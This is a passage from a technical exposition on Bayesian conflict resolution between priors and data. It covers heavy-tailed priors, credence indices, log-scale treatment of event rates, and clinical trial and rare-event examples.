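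Therefore m(x)/f(x) approaches 1, and the posterior density π(θ) f(x − θ)/m(x) approaches π(θ) at every θ. Because this limit is a probability density, the posterior probability of every event also converges to its prior probability.

The two parts of the integral correspond to two explanations of the observation. Either θ is ordinary and the error is huge, or θ itself is extreme. Both are improbable, but only their relative probability matters once the observation has occurred, and the source with the heavier tail produces huge values far more often. With Cauchy errors of scale 1, an error above 20 has a probability of about 1.6%, while a normal prior with standard deviation 1 gives θ above 20 a probability of less than 10⁻⁸⁸.

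The argument uses the power tail only to bound f(x/2)/f(x), so it works for any error density with such a bound and a flat enough tail. It also works for a group of observations that stay close together, since a product of power tails is a power tail. It fails for a density that falls like exp(−√x), because f(x/2)/f(x) then grows without bound, from about 19 at x = 100 to about 5 trillion at x = 10,000. The simple split is also not enough for regression, where an observation restricts only a combination of several parameters.

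### Which sources can lose their influence

The rule that the lighter tail prevails holds only when the other tail is heavy. The posterior converges to the prior only if f(x − θ)/f(x − θ′) approaches 1 for any two values θ and θ′ that the prior allows, so that the observation no longer favours one over the other. This is the flatness condition again. An observation whose error density lacks a flat tail therefore keeps some influence under any prior.

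In 1979, O'Hagan separated distributions that allow the rejection of outliers from those that resist it. The normal resists it, which follows from the formulas for the pull. With normal errors of variance σ², the posterior mean is x + σ² times the slope of log m. Differentiating this shows that the posterior mean rises with x at a rate equal to the posterior variance divided by σ². That rate is always positive, so the estimate can't rise for a while and then return to the prior mean, as it does with Cauchy errors. Because the prior and the errors can exchange roles, a normal prior can't lose all its influence either.

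The double exponential is the borderline case. Its ratio f(x − θ)/f(x) equals exp(θ/b) when x is larger than both θ and 0. The observation's influence stops growing because this ratio doesn't depend on x, but it doesn't disappear because the ratio isn't 1. For a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², multiplying by exp(θ/b) shifts the mean to τ²/b and leaves the variance unchanged. The same calculation with the roles of prior and likelihood exchanged gives the bounded influence in the earlier table.

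If the errors are normal and the prior has an even lighter tail, the prior still doesn't override the data. Meeden and Isaacson (1977), in *Approximate Behavior of the Posterior Distribution for a Large Observation*, studied a family of data distributions that includes the normal. They found that when the observation is large, the posterior is approximately normal around its peak, and the prior's tail determines how fast the estimate grows. For example, if the prior falls like exp(−θ⁴/4) and the error variance is 1, the posterior for an observation x peaks where x − θ = θ³, so the estimate grows like the cube root of x. An observation of 1,000 gives an estimate of about 10, which is much closer to the prior's center at 0 than to the observation, but the estimate still grows without limit as x increases.

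An analyst who wants the prior to prevail over extreme observations must therefore give the prior a light tail and also use an error distribution with tails heavy enough to allow for such observations.

### From moments to credence

Dawid's finite-average condition is awkward to check because k(θ) requires a maximum over every possible observation. O'Hagan (1979) gave an easier condition for any f that is continuous and positive, decreases beyond some point, and has a log density whose slope rises towards 0 in the tail. For such an f, k(θ) is at most a constant divided by f(θ) when θ is large, so it is enough to compare the two tails directly by checking that π(θ)/f(θ) has a finite integral.

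His 1990 work reduced the comparison to one number per source. A density has *credence* c if, over the whole line, it stays between two positive multiples of (1 + x²) to the power −c/2, so its tails decay like |x| to the power −c. A Student-t with d degrees of freedom has credence d + 1, so the Cauchy has credence 2 and the t with 4 degrees of freedom has credence 5. The number is called credence because, when sources conflict, the analyst is more prepared to believe the one with the higher value. Credence is separate from precision. For example, a very precise instrument that occasionally fails badly has a small scale and a low credence.

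Andrade and O'Hagan generalised the index with the theory of regular variation, which the mathematician Jovan Karamata began in 1930. A density is *regularly varying* with index −c if

f(λx)/f(x) → λ to the power −c, for every λ > 0

as x grows. Doubling the distance eventually divides the density by 2 to the power c. This definition admits tails that a pure power does not describe, such as log(x)/x³, which has index −3 but eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of x⁻³. Regular variation also makes the flatness condition easy to understand. Moving from x to x + h multiplies the distance by 1 + h/x, which approaches 1, so the density also changes by a factor that approaches 1.

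The definition also lets the left and right tails differ. Suppose an expert thinks that a quantity could be far higher than expected but is unlikely to be far lower, so the prior has credence 3 on the right and 9 on the left. If the errors have credence 5 on both sides, a reading far above the prior overrides it, since 3 is less than 5. A reading equally far below the prior loses its influence, since 9 is more than 5. When the errors are symmetric, a symmetric prior must treat the two readings the same way.

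In Andrade and O'Hagan's theorem for location parameters, errors with credence ρ lose all influence if the prior is light-tailed or has credence greater than ρ + 1. The theorem also requires f to be continuous and positive with a well-behaved tail, because regular variation describes only the far tails and the integral runs over the whole line. For scale parameters, such as a standard deviation, Andrade and O'Hagan find that the losing source keeps some influence, which matters for event rates.

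In 2009, Jairo Fúquene, John Cook and Pericchi published the Polynomial Tails Comparison Theorem, which concerns a Student-t prior whose centre moves away from a fixed likelihood. If the area under the likelihood's tails shrinks fast enough compared with the prior density, the posterior approaches the one that a uniform prior would give. The theorem doesn't require θ to be a location parameter, so it also covers binomial data on the log-odds scale.

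### Closing the gap

These conditions leave out some cases, such as Cauchy errors (credence 2) with a Student-t prior that has 2 degrees of freedom (credence 3). The prior has the lighter tail, but its variance is infinite, so Dawid's finite-average condition fails. Andrade and O'Hagan's theorem doesn't apply either, because 3 is not greater than 2 + 1. The argument that splits the integral at x/2 still covers this case, because the ratio of the prior's tail to the errors' tail falls like 1/x.

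Later work made this ratio the central condition. Andrade and Omey (2013), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, proved a version that doesn't need power tails. They assume that f is *subexponential*, meaning that it has a flat tail and that the density of the sum of two independent errors approaches 2f(x) for large x. The factor is 2 because a very large sum almost always comes from one very large term, which can be either of the two. Power tails have this property, and so does a density that falls like exp(−√x), which Andrade and O'Hagan classify as light-tailed with infinite credence. Andrade and Omey show that if π(x)/f(x) goes to 0 in both tails, then m(x)/f(x) approaches 1 and the posterior converges to the prior.

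The proof divides the line into a long middle stretch around the prior's centre and the two regions beyond it. In each outer region π is at most εf, so that region contributes to m(x) at most ε times the density of the sum of two errors, or about 2εf(x). In the middle, because the tail of f is flat, the contribution approaches f(x) times the prior probability of that stretch, which is nearly 1. The total differs from f(x) by at most 5εf(x), and ε can be as small as we like.

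Comparison with Andrade and Omey's other theorems shows the size of this improvement. For a group of outliers that need not stay close together, those theorems require the prior probability beyond x to become negligible compared with the product of the outliers' densities. With power tails and a single outlier, c must again exceed ρ + 1, because the prior probability beyond x falls one power more slowly than the prior density at x. The ratio condition requires only that c exceed ρ.

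No weaker condition is enough for power tails. If the tails are proportional, so that π(x) approaches αf(x) for some positive α, Andrade and Omey show that m(x) approaches (1 + α)f(x). The posterior then leaves a share 1/(1 + α) of its probability near the prior, and the remaining α/(1 + α) moves with the observation. Two Cauchy distributions with equal scales have α = 1, which gives the even split in the earlier example. If the errors have half the prior's scale, α is 2, so one third of the probability stays near the prior and two thirds goes with the data, however large the conflict becomes. The more precise source gets the larger share. In a remark on groups of observations, Andrade and Omey claim complete rejection for proportional tails, but this contradicts their own theorem.

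For single sources with power tails, the classification is therefore complete. Whichever of the prior and the data has the higher credence overrides the other, and both explanations survive if the credences are equal.

Dawid's stronger condition is still useful because convergence of the posterior distribution doesn't guarantee convergence of its mean. In the example with Cauchy errors and a t prior with 2 degrees of freedom, both with scale 1, a small share of the posterior stays near x. That share is about π/x (π ≈ 3.14), which vanishes as x grows. But it lies at a distance x from the prior's centre, so it still adds about 3.14 to the posterior mean. The mean therefore doesn't return to 0, although the posterior median does. In general, the mean returns to the prior mean only if the prior's credence exceeds that of the errors by more than one. If the difference is less than one, the mean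 grows without limit even as the probability near the prior approaches 100%.

### Groups of sources

Most analyses have several observations, and their credences add. If one likelihood falls like x to the power −c₁ and another like x to the power −c₂, their product falls like x to the power −(c₁ + c₂). Andrade and O'Hagan make this precise by defining observations as agreeing if they stay at fixed distances from a common centre while that centre moves. In a conflict, a group that agrees acts like one source whose credence is the sum of the group's credences. When two groups conflict, the one with the larger total prevails.

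Suppose the prior is a Student-t with 8 degrees of freedom, which has credence 9, and the observations have Cauchy errors, which have credence 2 each. Four observations that agree with each other have a total credence of 8, so the prior overrides them in the limit as their distance from it grows. A fifth that agrees with them raises the total to 10, and the observations then override the prior. If the errors instead have a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has credence 5, the prior overrides one observation, but two that agree override the prior.

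The same addition settles conflicts within the data. If all n observations have the same power-tailed errors and the prior is vague, a group of k outliers loses influence when k is less than half of n. An informative prior adds its credence to the group it agrees with.

The older theorems also don't cover the example with four observations. Andrade and O'Hagan's theorem for location parameters requires the prior's credence of 9 to be greater than 8 + 1, which it is not, so their general rule about totals goes slightly beyond what they prove. Andrade and Omey's ratio condition covers the example, since the ratio of the two tails falls like 1/x.

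Adding credences also requires the observations to be independent given θ. Suppose five reports rely on the same instrument, whose error has a Cauchy distribution. Because the reports share that error, their joint likelihood falls no faster than a single Cauchy density, and the group's credence is 2 instead of 10. A prior with credence between 2 and 10 therefore overrides all five reports, although five independent reports would have overridden it.

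### How large the conflict has to be

A limit theorem describes what happens as the conflict between prior and data grows without bound. It does not establish how far apart they must be before the limit is a good approximation, and that distance can be very large.

When the two sources are far apart, the posterior consists of one part near the prior's centre and another near the data. With power tails, the odds in favour of the part near the prior are approximately

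constant × x to the power (c − ρ)

where c is the credence of the prior and ρ is the total credence of the data. The difference in credence sets how fast the odds change with distance. The constant depends on the scales and on the whole shape of the densities.

For a single observation x with Cauchy errors of scale 1 and a t prior with 4 degrees of freedom and the same scale, the credences are 2 and 5, so the odds in favour of the prior grow like x³. At x = 20 they are already more than 200 to 1, and the limit theorem describes the analysis well.

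The next example sets the prior of credence 9 against four Cauchy observations, all at the same point x, with every scale again equal to 1. The difference in credence is 1, so the odds in favour of the prior's centre grow only in proportion to x, as about x/4,400. The table gives the posterior probability near the prior's centre.

| Distance x of the four observations | Probability near the prior |
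|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

The prior does survive the four observations, as the rule of credences implies, but only when the distance between prior and data is thousands of times the scale of either. At any distance an analyst is likely to meet, the observations override the prior almost completely. This happens because the prior, a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, has a fairly heavy tail, and four agreeing observations make a much sharper peak than the prior does.

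Changing the scales can reverse this result even if the credences stay the same. In this example, the odds for the prior are proportional to the seventh power of the ratio of the error scale to the prior scale. With four observations at a distance of 100, the posterior probability near the prior is 2% when the scales are equal and more than 99% when the error scale is four times the prior scale.

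With five observations, the total credence of the data is 10, and the posterior is already close to its limit at x = 10, where only about 0.01% of the probability remains near the prior. According to the theorem, five observations override the prior in the limit and four do not, but at a distance of 10 four observations also override it.

Credence is therefore a good guide when the totals differ by several points and the scales are similar, but a poor one when the totals are close. An analyst who chooses a prior for its credence should calculate the posterior for a few conflicts of realistic size, because the data may override the prior at every distance that could occur, even if the prior dominates in the limit.

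## Rates and probabilities: why the scale matters

The theorems about credence concern location parameters, where the typical size of the error is the same whatever the true value is. Event rates don't behave this way. One event in 10,000 years and one in 100 years differ by less than 0.01 events a year, but by a factor of 100, and people who disagree about rare events usually disagree by factors like this. On a logarithmic scale, equal factors become equal distances, so the theorems apply again. Changing the scale also changes which priors are heavy-tailed.

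### What the logarithm does to a tail

Suppose that events occur independently at a constant rate λ, and that an observer counts x of them during an exposure T, such as a number of years. The count then has a Poisson distribution, and the likelihood is proportional to λ to the power x, times exp(−λT). Written in terms of the log-rate η = log λ, it is proportional to

exp(x(η + log T) − e^(η + log T))

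The likelihood depends on η and log T only through their sum. If the exposure gets shorter while the count stays the same, the likelihood shifts along the η axis without changing shape, as it does for a location parameter when the observation changes. It peaks at log(x/T) and has a width of roughly 1/√x.

The prior density also has to be converted. A fixed step in the log-rate η covers a range of rates whose width is proportional to λ, so the density of η is λ times the density of λ.

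A lognormal prior is heavy-tailed on the rate but light-tailed on the log-rate. Its density on the rate falls more slowly than any exponential. With a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log-rate, the probability of a rate above 100 is about two in a million, compared with less than 10⁻³⁰ under an exponential distribution with the same median. On the log-rate, the prior is a normal distribution, and a rate of 100 is 4.6 standard deviations from the centre.

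Power tails also become lighter on the log scale. A Pareto tail, which falls like λ to the power −(α + 1), becomes exp(−αη) on the log-rate η. This is the tail of the double exponential distribution, the borderline case between priors that keep all their influence and priors that lose it. For a prior to have a power tail on the log-rate, its density in λ must fall like 1/(λ (log λ)^c), which is slower than any Pareto tail.

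Andrade and O'Hagan give the example of an inverse-gamma distribution, whose power tail disappears when one takes logarithms. They conclude that Dawid's results can't simply be carried over to scale parameters, because the transformed distributions don't have comparable tails and are unrealistic as models. They are right about the tails of the standard distributions, but an analyst can choose a prior with a power tail on the log-rate, and Dawid's theorem then applies to it directly.

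### The average built into a gamma prior

The usual prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ to the power a − 1, times exp(−bλ). It is *conjugate*, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family, and the posterior mean is

(a + x)/(b + T)

The prior acts like an earlier record of *a* events in an exposure of *b*. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean *a*/*b* and the observed rate *x*/*T*, with weights *b*/(*b* + *T*) and *T*/(*b* + *T*). These weights don't depend on whether the two rates agree.

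The beta prior for a probability works the same way. With parameters a and b, and x successes in n trials, the posterior mean is (a + x)/(a + b + n). Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, call such an analysis "dogmatic" because it treats prior and data alike however much they conflict.

The gamma prior is also asymmetric on the log-rate scale. Its lower tail falls exponentially, like exp(aη), while its upper tail falls like exp(−b e^η), which is far faster than a normal tail. The prior therefore pulls the estimate back much more strongly when a record shows an unexpectedly high rate than when it shows an unexpectedly low one.

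### A Poisson count under five priors

The formula for the pull in the normal case has an exact counterpart here. The slope of the posterior density of η integrates to zero, provided that x is at least 1. Writing out that slope gives

T × (posterior mean of λ) = x − (posterior average of the steepness of log p)

where p is the prior density of the log-rate and the steepness is the rate at which log p falls as η rises. The left-hand side is the number of events that the posterior mean implies for the period, so the prior in effect removes events from the count or adds them to it.

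Pericchi, Sansó and Smith (1993), in *Posterior Cumulant Relationships in Bayesian Inference Involving the Exponential Family*, compared three priors on the log-rate for a Poisson count. The normal prior had unbounded influence, the logistic prior had bounded influence, and the analysis discarded the Student-t prior when it conflicted with the data. These differences follow from the formula. As with normal errors, the steepness grows without limit for a normal prior and eventually falls back to zero for a t prior. For a logistic prior, which is bell-shaped with exponential tails, the steepness never exceeds 1/s, where s is the prior's scale.

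Suppose the prior median is one event in 1,000 years, with quartiles at about half and twice that rate. The normal prior on the log-rate then has a standard deviation of 1, the logistic has a scale of 0.61, and the t with 4 degrees of freedom and the Cauchy have scales of 0.91 and 0.67, as before. A gamma prior can't match both quartiles exactly, but one with a = 1.28 and b = 0.97 (in thousands of years) has the same median and almost the same ratio between the quartiles. The table gives the posterior mean rate per 1,000 years for four events observed over three different periods.

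| Prior | 4 events in 40 years | 4 events in 146 days | 4 events in 400,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior information | 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| Gamma on the rate | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.013 |
| Normal on the log-rate | 25 | 85 | 0.020 |
| Logistic on the log-rate | 60 | 5,900 | 0.014 |
| Student-t on the log-rate, d = 4 | 74 | 8,600 | 0.012 |
| Cauchy on the log-rate | 89 | 9,400 | 0.011 |

Under the gamma prior, four events in 40 years and four events in 146 days give nearly the same estimate, about 5.28/0.97, because both exposures are tiny compared with b. When the observed rate is far below the prior, the prior does little harm, since it only adds 1.28 events to the count.

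The normal prior has the same effect on the estimate as removing three of the four events from the 40-year record. If the same four events occurred in ever shorter periods, the estimate would rise towards a limit of 90 per 1,000 years, so even four events in one second would imply only about one event every 11 years. The likelihood's influence is bounded because its lower tail is exponential and the prior is normal.

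The logistic prior removes 1.6 events from each of the two shorter records, so its estimate is about 40% too low however far the data are from the prior. This is a fixed shift in the log-rate. The bound on the shift is useful only when the count is larger than 1/s. A single event could not outweigh the logistic tail, and the estimate would stay near the prior.

The t prior has the effect of removing 1.0 events from the 40-year record and 0.5 from the 146-day record. The Cauchy prior removes 0.5 and 0.2. These are the only priors in the table that the data override as the conflict grows. Overriding the prior is appropriate if the Poisson model is correct. If events come in clusters, four events in 146 days may be one accident counted four times, and the model for the data needs the heavier tail instead of the prior.

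### The families side by side

The next table classifies the common priors by their tails on both scales. For a probability p, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) replaces the log-rate, and it is close to log p when p is small. The last column assumes enough events for the likelihood to fall faster than the prior on the log scale.

| Prior | Tail on the original scale | Lower tail, log scale | Upper tail, log scale | Effect of a growing conflict |
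|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma (rate) | Light | Exponential | Lighter than normal | Unbounded influence if the data are above the prior, bounded if below |
| Lognormal (rate) | Heavy, but lighter than any power | Normal | Normal | Unbounded influence |
| Pareto-tailed (rate) | Heavy, a power | Depends on the density near zero | Exponential | Bounded influence if the data are above the prior |
| Log-t, d degrees of freedom (rate) | Heavier than any Pareto tail | Power, credence d + 1 | Power, credence d + 1 | Data override the prior |
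| Log-Cauchy (rate) | Heavier than any Pareto tail | Power, credence 2 | Power, credence 2 | Data override the prior |
| Beta (probability) | Powers of p near 0 and of 1 − p near 1 | Exponential | Exponential | Bounded influence, but the bound can be very large |
| Logit-normal (probability) | Vanishes faster than any power at 0 and 1 | Normal | Normal | Unbounded influence |

A log-t or log-Cauchy prior on a rate is a t or Cauchy prior on the log-rate, and a logit-normal prior on a probability is a normal prior on the log-odds. A t or Cauchy prior on the log-odds behaves like the same prior on the log-rate.

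The entry for the beta prior appears to contradict Fúquene and colleagues, who prove that its influence is unbounded. Their proof moves the prior away from the data by letting a or b grow without limit, which also makes the prior more concentrated. If a and b stay fixed and the data move instead, the prior adds only a successes and b failures, so its influence is bounded. For a rare event that influence is still large, because b is large. A beta prior with a = 1 and b = 999 has a mean of one in 1,000. After 4 events in 40 trials, its posterior mean is 5/1,040, or about 0.5%, against an observed 10%.

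An analyst who chooses a lognormal or Pareto-tailed prior because it is "heavy-tailed" may get a prior that the data never override. The prior's tails have to be heavy on the scale where the conflict occurs.

### Partial and full override of scale parameters

Rates are closely related to *scale parameters*, which multiply a quantity instead of shifting it. Examples include the standard deviation of an error and the average waiting time between events, which is 1/λ when events occur at rate λ. Andrade and O'Hagan worked out what happens to a scale parameter θ when an observation y conflicts with the prior.

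The observation has density (1/θ)h(y/θ), where h falls like y to the power −(ρ + 1). As y grows, they divide the likelihood by h(y), which doesn't depend on θ:

(1/θ) h(y/θ)/h(y) → θ to the power ρ

The posterior therefore converges to a density proportional to θ^ρ p(θ), where p is the prior, provided that θ raised to a power slightly above ρ has a finite prior mean. The factor θ^ρ remains however far away the outlier is, whereas for a location parameter the corresponding ratio approaches 1 and the outlier's influence disappears. The two cases differ because adding a constant to a very large number barely changes it in relative terms, while multiplying it by a constant always changes it by that factor.

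Andrade and O'Hagan call this partial rejection, and on the log scale it is the bounded influence of an exponential tail. If the prior has the heavier tail and falls like θ^(−(ρ + 1)), the posterior is approximately proportional to θ^(−(ρ + 1)) times the likelihood, so it still depends on the prior's exponent but hardly on its centre or width. The logistic prior in the Poisson example falls like λ^(−2.63) on the rate scale, so ρ is 1.63 and the mean rate in the limit is (4 − 1.63)/T, which gives the 5,900 in the table.

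Their numerical example estimates the standard deviation from five observations: 1, 2, 2, 4 and an outlier. With normal errors, the posterior mean grows without limit as the outlier moves away. With t errors and 4 degrees of freedom, it levels off. They report a limit of 4.76, compared with 2.69 without the outlier, but their formula for the limit gives about 3.9 with the stated prior, compared with 2.4 without the outlier. By either calculation, an observation that the t model is supposed to treat as an error still raises the estimate by more than half.

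Partial override can also occur with location parameters. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (Desgagné, 2015) gives the example of a sample containing 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and four equal values that move off to infinity. With double exponential errors and a flat prior, the most probable centre is the sample median, 50. If the four outliers lost all their influence, the centre would be around 30.

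To remove the remaining influence on a scale parameter, a density needs a tail that is flat under multiplication. Desgagné defines a function g as *log-regularly varying* with index ρ if

g(z^ν)/g(z) → ν to the power −ρ, for every ν > 0

as z grows. Squaring z eventually divides g by 2^ρ, but doubling z makes almost no difference. For a density f, the condition applies to g(z) = z f(z), which then behaves like (log z) to the power −ρ, and ρ must be at least 1 for the total probability to be finite. This is regular variation with log z in place of z. A log-t prior with d degrees of freedom has index d + 1, the credence of the t on the log scale.

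Desgagné (2013), in *Full Robustness in Bayesian Modelling of a Scale Parameter*, proved that with suitable tails of this kind, the posterior converges to the one based only on the non-conflicting information as the conflicting values tend to zero or to infinity. The result covers misplaced priors as well as outliers. He used the method to combine the opinions of several experts, comparing robust and non-robust models.

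The same requirement arises when estimating a location parameter with an unknown scale. According to *Reconciliating Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024), Student-t errors are not heavy-tailed enough to remove all influence of outliers in linear regression. A density that is normal in the middle and has tails like 1/(|z| (log|z|)^c), with c above 1, is heavy enough. An analyst can thus keep the usual model for ordinary observations and change only the treatment of extreme ones.

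### The missing moments of a log-t prior

The drawback of a log-t prior is that it has no moments. The mean of λ is the average of e^η. The t density shrinks only as a power of η, more slowly than e^η grows, so the average is infinite for any number of degrees of freedom. Before any data arrive, the expected number of events next year is therefore infinite, even if the prior median is one event in 1,000 years.

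For a Poisson rate, any exposure T > 0 makes every posterior moment finite, because the likelihood contains the factor exp(−λT). The expected waiting time 1/λ is also finite once at least one event has occurred. The prior's missing moments therefore affect decisions made from the prior alone, such as those based on expected losses, more than estimates from data.

Capping the rate makes the prior mean finite too, but the mean then depends heavily on the cap. The Cauchy prior on the log-rate from the Poisson example gives 1.6% of its probability to rates above 1,000 events a year, compared with about 0.006% for the t with 4 degrees of freedom. If rates are capped at 1,000, the Cauchy prior's mean is about 1.4 events a year, more than 1,000 times its median. A cap ten times higher would raise the mean about sevenfold but would hardly move the median and quartiles.

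A probability can't exceed 1, so all its moments exist under any prior. The same is true of the probability of at least one event in a year, 1 − exp(−λ). The mean can still be far from the median. If the median of p is one in 1,000 and the prior on the log-odds is a Cauchy with scale 0.67, the mean of p is about 3.5%. Most of that comes from the 3% chance that p is above one half. With the matching normal prior, the mean is 0.16%. An analyst who needs the mean for a decision is relying on the tail of the prior, which is the part an expert is least able to specify. Using a heavy-tailed prior exposes this dependence but doesn't remove it.

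### Clinical trials with Cauchy and beta priors

Fúquene and colleagues tested these ideas on trial data. In their first example, adapted from a textbook, experience with similar compounds suggests that a drug will help about 20% of patients, with a plausible range from 0 to 40%. They represent this with a beta prior with a = 3 and b = 12. In the trial, 16 of 20 patients respond. Under the prior, the chance of 16 or more responses is about one in 5,000.

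The alternative is a Cauchy prior on the log-odds with the same centre and scale as the beta prior, −1.52 and 0.69.

| | Beta prior | Cauchy prior | Data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated log-odds | 0.18 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| Variance of the log-odds | 0.12 | 0.33 | – |
| Estimated response rate | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Expected responses in 40 more patients | 22 | 31 | 32 |

The beta analysis gives a response rate of 54%, which is implausible given either the earlier compounds or the trial. It also has a smaller variance than the Cauchy analysis. The effective count works for binomial data as it does for Poisson data, with n in place of T. By that measure, the beta prior removes about five of the 16 responses and the Cauchy prior removes fewer than one.

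Fúquene and colleagues set the Cauchy's scale equal to the standard deviation of the beta prior on the log-odds, which makes the Cauchy wider than the beta prior in the middle as well as in the tails. This choice of scale accounts for little of the difference between the estimates. A Cauchy with approximately the same quartiles as the beta prior would be a third narrower but would give nearly the same estimate, because the scale barely matters when the data are this far from the center of the prior.

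Their theorem guarantees that the data override a distant Cauchy prior if the trial includes at least one success and one failure. If either is missing, the likelihood flattens out on one side of the log-odds scale, so it fails the theorem's condition on its tails.

The second example uses real trials of a rotavirus vaccine. In Finland, 8 of 1,128 vaccinated children and 92 of 1,145 children given a placebo had gastroenteritis. In Venezuela, the figures were 70 of 1,112 and 135 of 1,095. The *odds ratio* is the odds of illness with the vaccine divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the vaccine. The prior comes from the Finnish trial and has a log odds ratio of −2.45 with a standard deviation of 0.36. The Venezuelan data give −0.73 with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates are 4.4 combined standard deviations apart.

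| Analysis of the Venezuelan trial | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prior from Finland | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Cauchy prior from Finland | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| Data alone | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.65 |

The Venezuelan trial carried about six times as much information as the Finnish one, but the normal prior still moved the estimate by nearly two standard errors, while the Cauchy prior moved it by 0.2. The original investigators concluded that the responses in the two countries really did differ, because the children's exposure to the virus differed, which supports discarding the prior for Venezuela. But the vaccine works in all three analyses, and the difference between a 63% and a 53% reduction in the odds might not change a decision. Neither trial alone gives the right answer for a doctor in a third country, and the difference between the two trials is the best evidence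 of how much the effect varies from place to place.

Fúquene and colleagues also try a prior that James Berger proposed, a mixture of normal distributions with tails like the Cauchy's. It gives exact formulas when the likelihood is normal, and its results in both examples are almost identical to the Cauchy's. Computational convenience is therefore a weak reason to use conjugate priors.

A referee of their paper objected that a researcher who had built a prior carefully would want it to count, or would at least want someone to investigate its conflict with the data. They reply that nobody can say whether their belief follows a normal distribution or a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, so technical criteria such as robustness should determine the choice of tails. The reply is convincing about the shape of the tails, but it doesn't address the need to investigate the conflict. An analysis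 that discards a prior automatically can hide the conflict from readers who see only the posterior.

How an analyst fits the heavy-tailed prior also matters. *Skeptical and Optimistic Robust Priors for Clinical Trials* (Cook, Fúquene and Pericchi Guerra, 2011) studies a trial in which 26 of 97 patients died on the conventional treatment and 13 of 193 on the new drug. The log odds ratio is −1.6, with a standard error of 0.36. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect and gives only a 2.5% probability that the drug at least halves the odds of death. A normal prior that meets these conditions has a standard deviation of 0.35, while a Cauchy prior that meets them has a scale of 0.05.

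With the normal prior, the posterior odds ratio is 0.46 and the probability that the drug at least halves the odds is 0.62. With the Cauchy prior, Cook and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.22 and a probability of 0.95. Direct calculation with the stated prior confirms the probability but gives an odds ratio nearer 0.25. An optimistic prior centred on a halving of the odds leads to similar conclusions whether it is normal or Cauchy. They conclude that sceptics and optimists agree sooner with heavy-tailed priors, so a trial can end sooner.

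This holds for a drug as effective as this one. The Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.05 puts half its probability on odds ratios between about 0.95 and 1.05, a much stronger belief in no effect than the normal prior's. If the trial had found that the drug halved the odds, with the same standard error, the posterior odds ratio would be about 0.71 under the normal prior and 0.86 under the Cauchy. A Cauchy matched to a normal prior at an outer quantile, instead of at the quartiles, is much narrower than the normal in the middle. It therefore shrinks a moderate result more than the normal does, though it has little influence on a dramatic one.

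## No events, one event, three events

In the earlier Poisson example, four events were enough for the posterior to follow the data under the Student-t and Cauchy priors. Records of rare catastrophes usually contain fewer events, and often none. With so few events the likelihood is lopsided, so the upper and lower tails of the prior affect the posterior in different ways.

### What a clean record rules out

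For x events in an exposure T, the likelihood of the log-rate η is proportional to exp(xη − Te^η). With no events this becomes

exp(−Te^η)

which is the probability of a clean record at that rate. It is 90% if the rate is 0.1/T, 37% at 1/T, 5% at 3/T and about 0.005% at 10/T. The 5% point gives the "rule of three", by which a clean record of length T puts an upper 95% bound of about 3/T on the rate. Below 0.1/T the likelihood is nearly flat. A rate of one in a million years and a rate of one in a trillion years explain a clean century equally well.

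A clean record can therefore only cut off the upper part of the prior. It cannot override the prior, because the likelihood does not concentrate around any value, so the theorem of Fúquene and colleagues doesn't apply. For any two rates far below 1/T, the ratio of posterior densities nearly equals the ratio of prior densities, however long the record is.

Priors that are meant to carry no information disagree here as well. If the prior is uniform in the rate, a clean record gives a posterior mean of 1/T. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, gives half of that. A prior that is uniform in the log-rate gives no valid posterior, because the total probability is infinite. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for informative priors partly because noninformative ones can give conflicting results. It also warns that upper 95% bounds, which analysts use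 to be conservative, may cause problems in later calculations. For example, if ten separate hazards each have a clean record of 1,000 years, their upper bounds add up to 0.03 events a year, which implies about 30 events over the 1,000 years in which none occurred.

Analysts of power grids meet the same problem with equipment that has never failed. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates how often each power source on a grid trips, using four years of incident reports. A source with no trips has an observed rate of zero, which would remove it from the risk calculation whatever its capacity. The paper therefore gives each of six classes of technology its own gamma prior, which keeps every estimate above zero. The prior hardly affects the estimate for the IFA interconnector, which tripped 53 times, but the estimate for a wind farm with no trips comes mostly from the prior.

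### One year of data against a stated range

The following example is invented. An expert puts the median rate of some event at 0.001 a year, with a 90% range from 0.0001 to 0.01, and we then observe one year. Three priors match the expert's median and range exactly:

- a lognormal prior, with a standard deviation of 1.40 on the log-rate;
- a double exponential prior on the log-rate, with a scale of 1;
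- a log-Cauchy prior, with a scale of 0.36 on the log-rate.

The table gives the peaks of the posterior density of the log-rate, converted back to events per year.

| Events in the year | Lognormal | Double exponential on the log-rate | Log-Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.0070 | Nearly flat from 0.001 to a few tenths | 0.0011 and 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
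| 3 | 0.23 | 2.0 | 2.75 |

A year with no events was expected, so it moves none of the peaks. But it lowers the mean rate under the log-Cauchy prior from infinity to about 0.0045, compared with 0.0026 under the lognormal. The mean falls because a year with no events removes most of the probability that the log-Cauchy prior gave to rates of several events a year.

After one event, the log-Cauchy posterior has two parts. About 24% of the probability lies below 0.007 a year, and if the true rate is there, the expert was right and the year was unlucky. The other 76% lies above it, spread widely around a peak at 0.70, and if the true rate is there, the expert was wrong. The low point between the two parts is at 0.0070, which is also where the lognormal posterior peaks.

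The lognormal prior gives rates above one a year a probability of about four in ten million, while the log-Cauchy gives them 1.7%. Both priors fit the expert's stated range, which requires only that 5% of the probability lie above 0.01.

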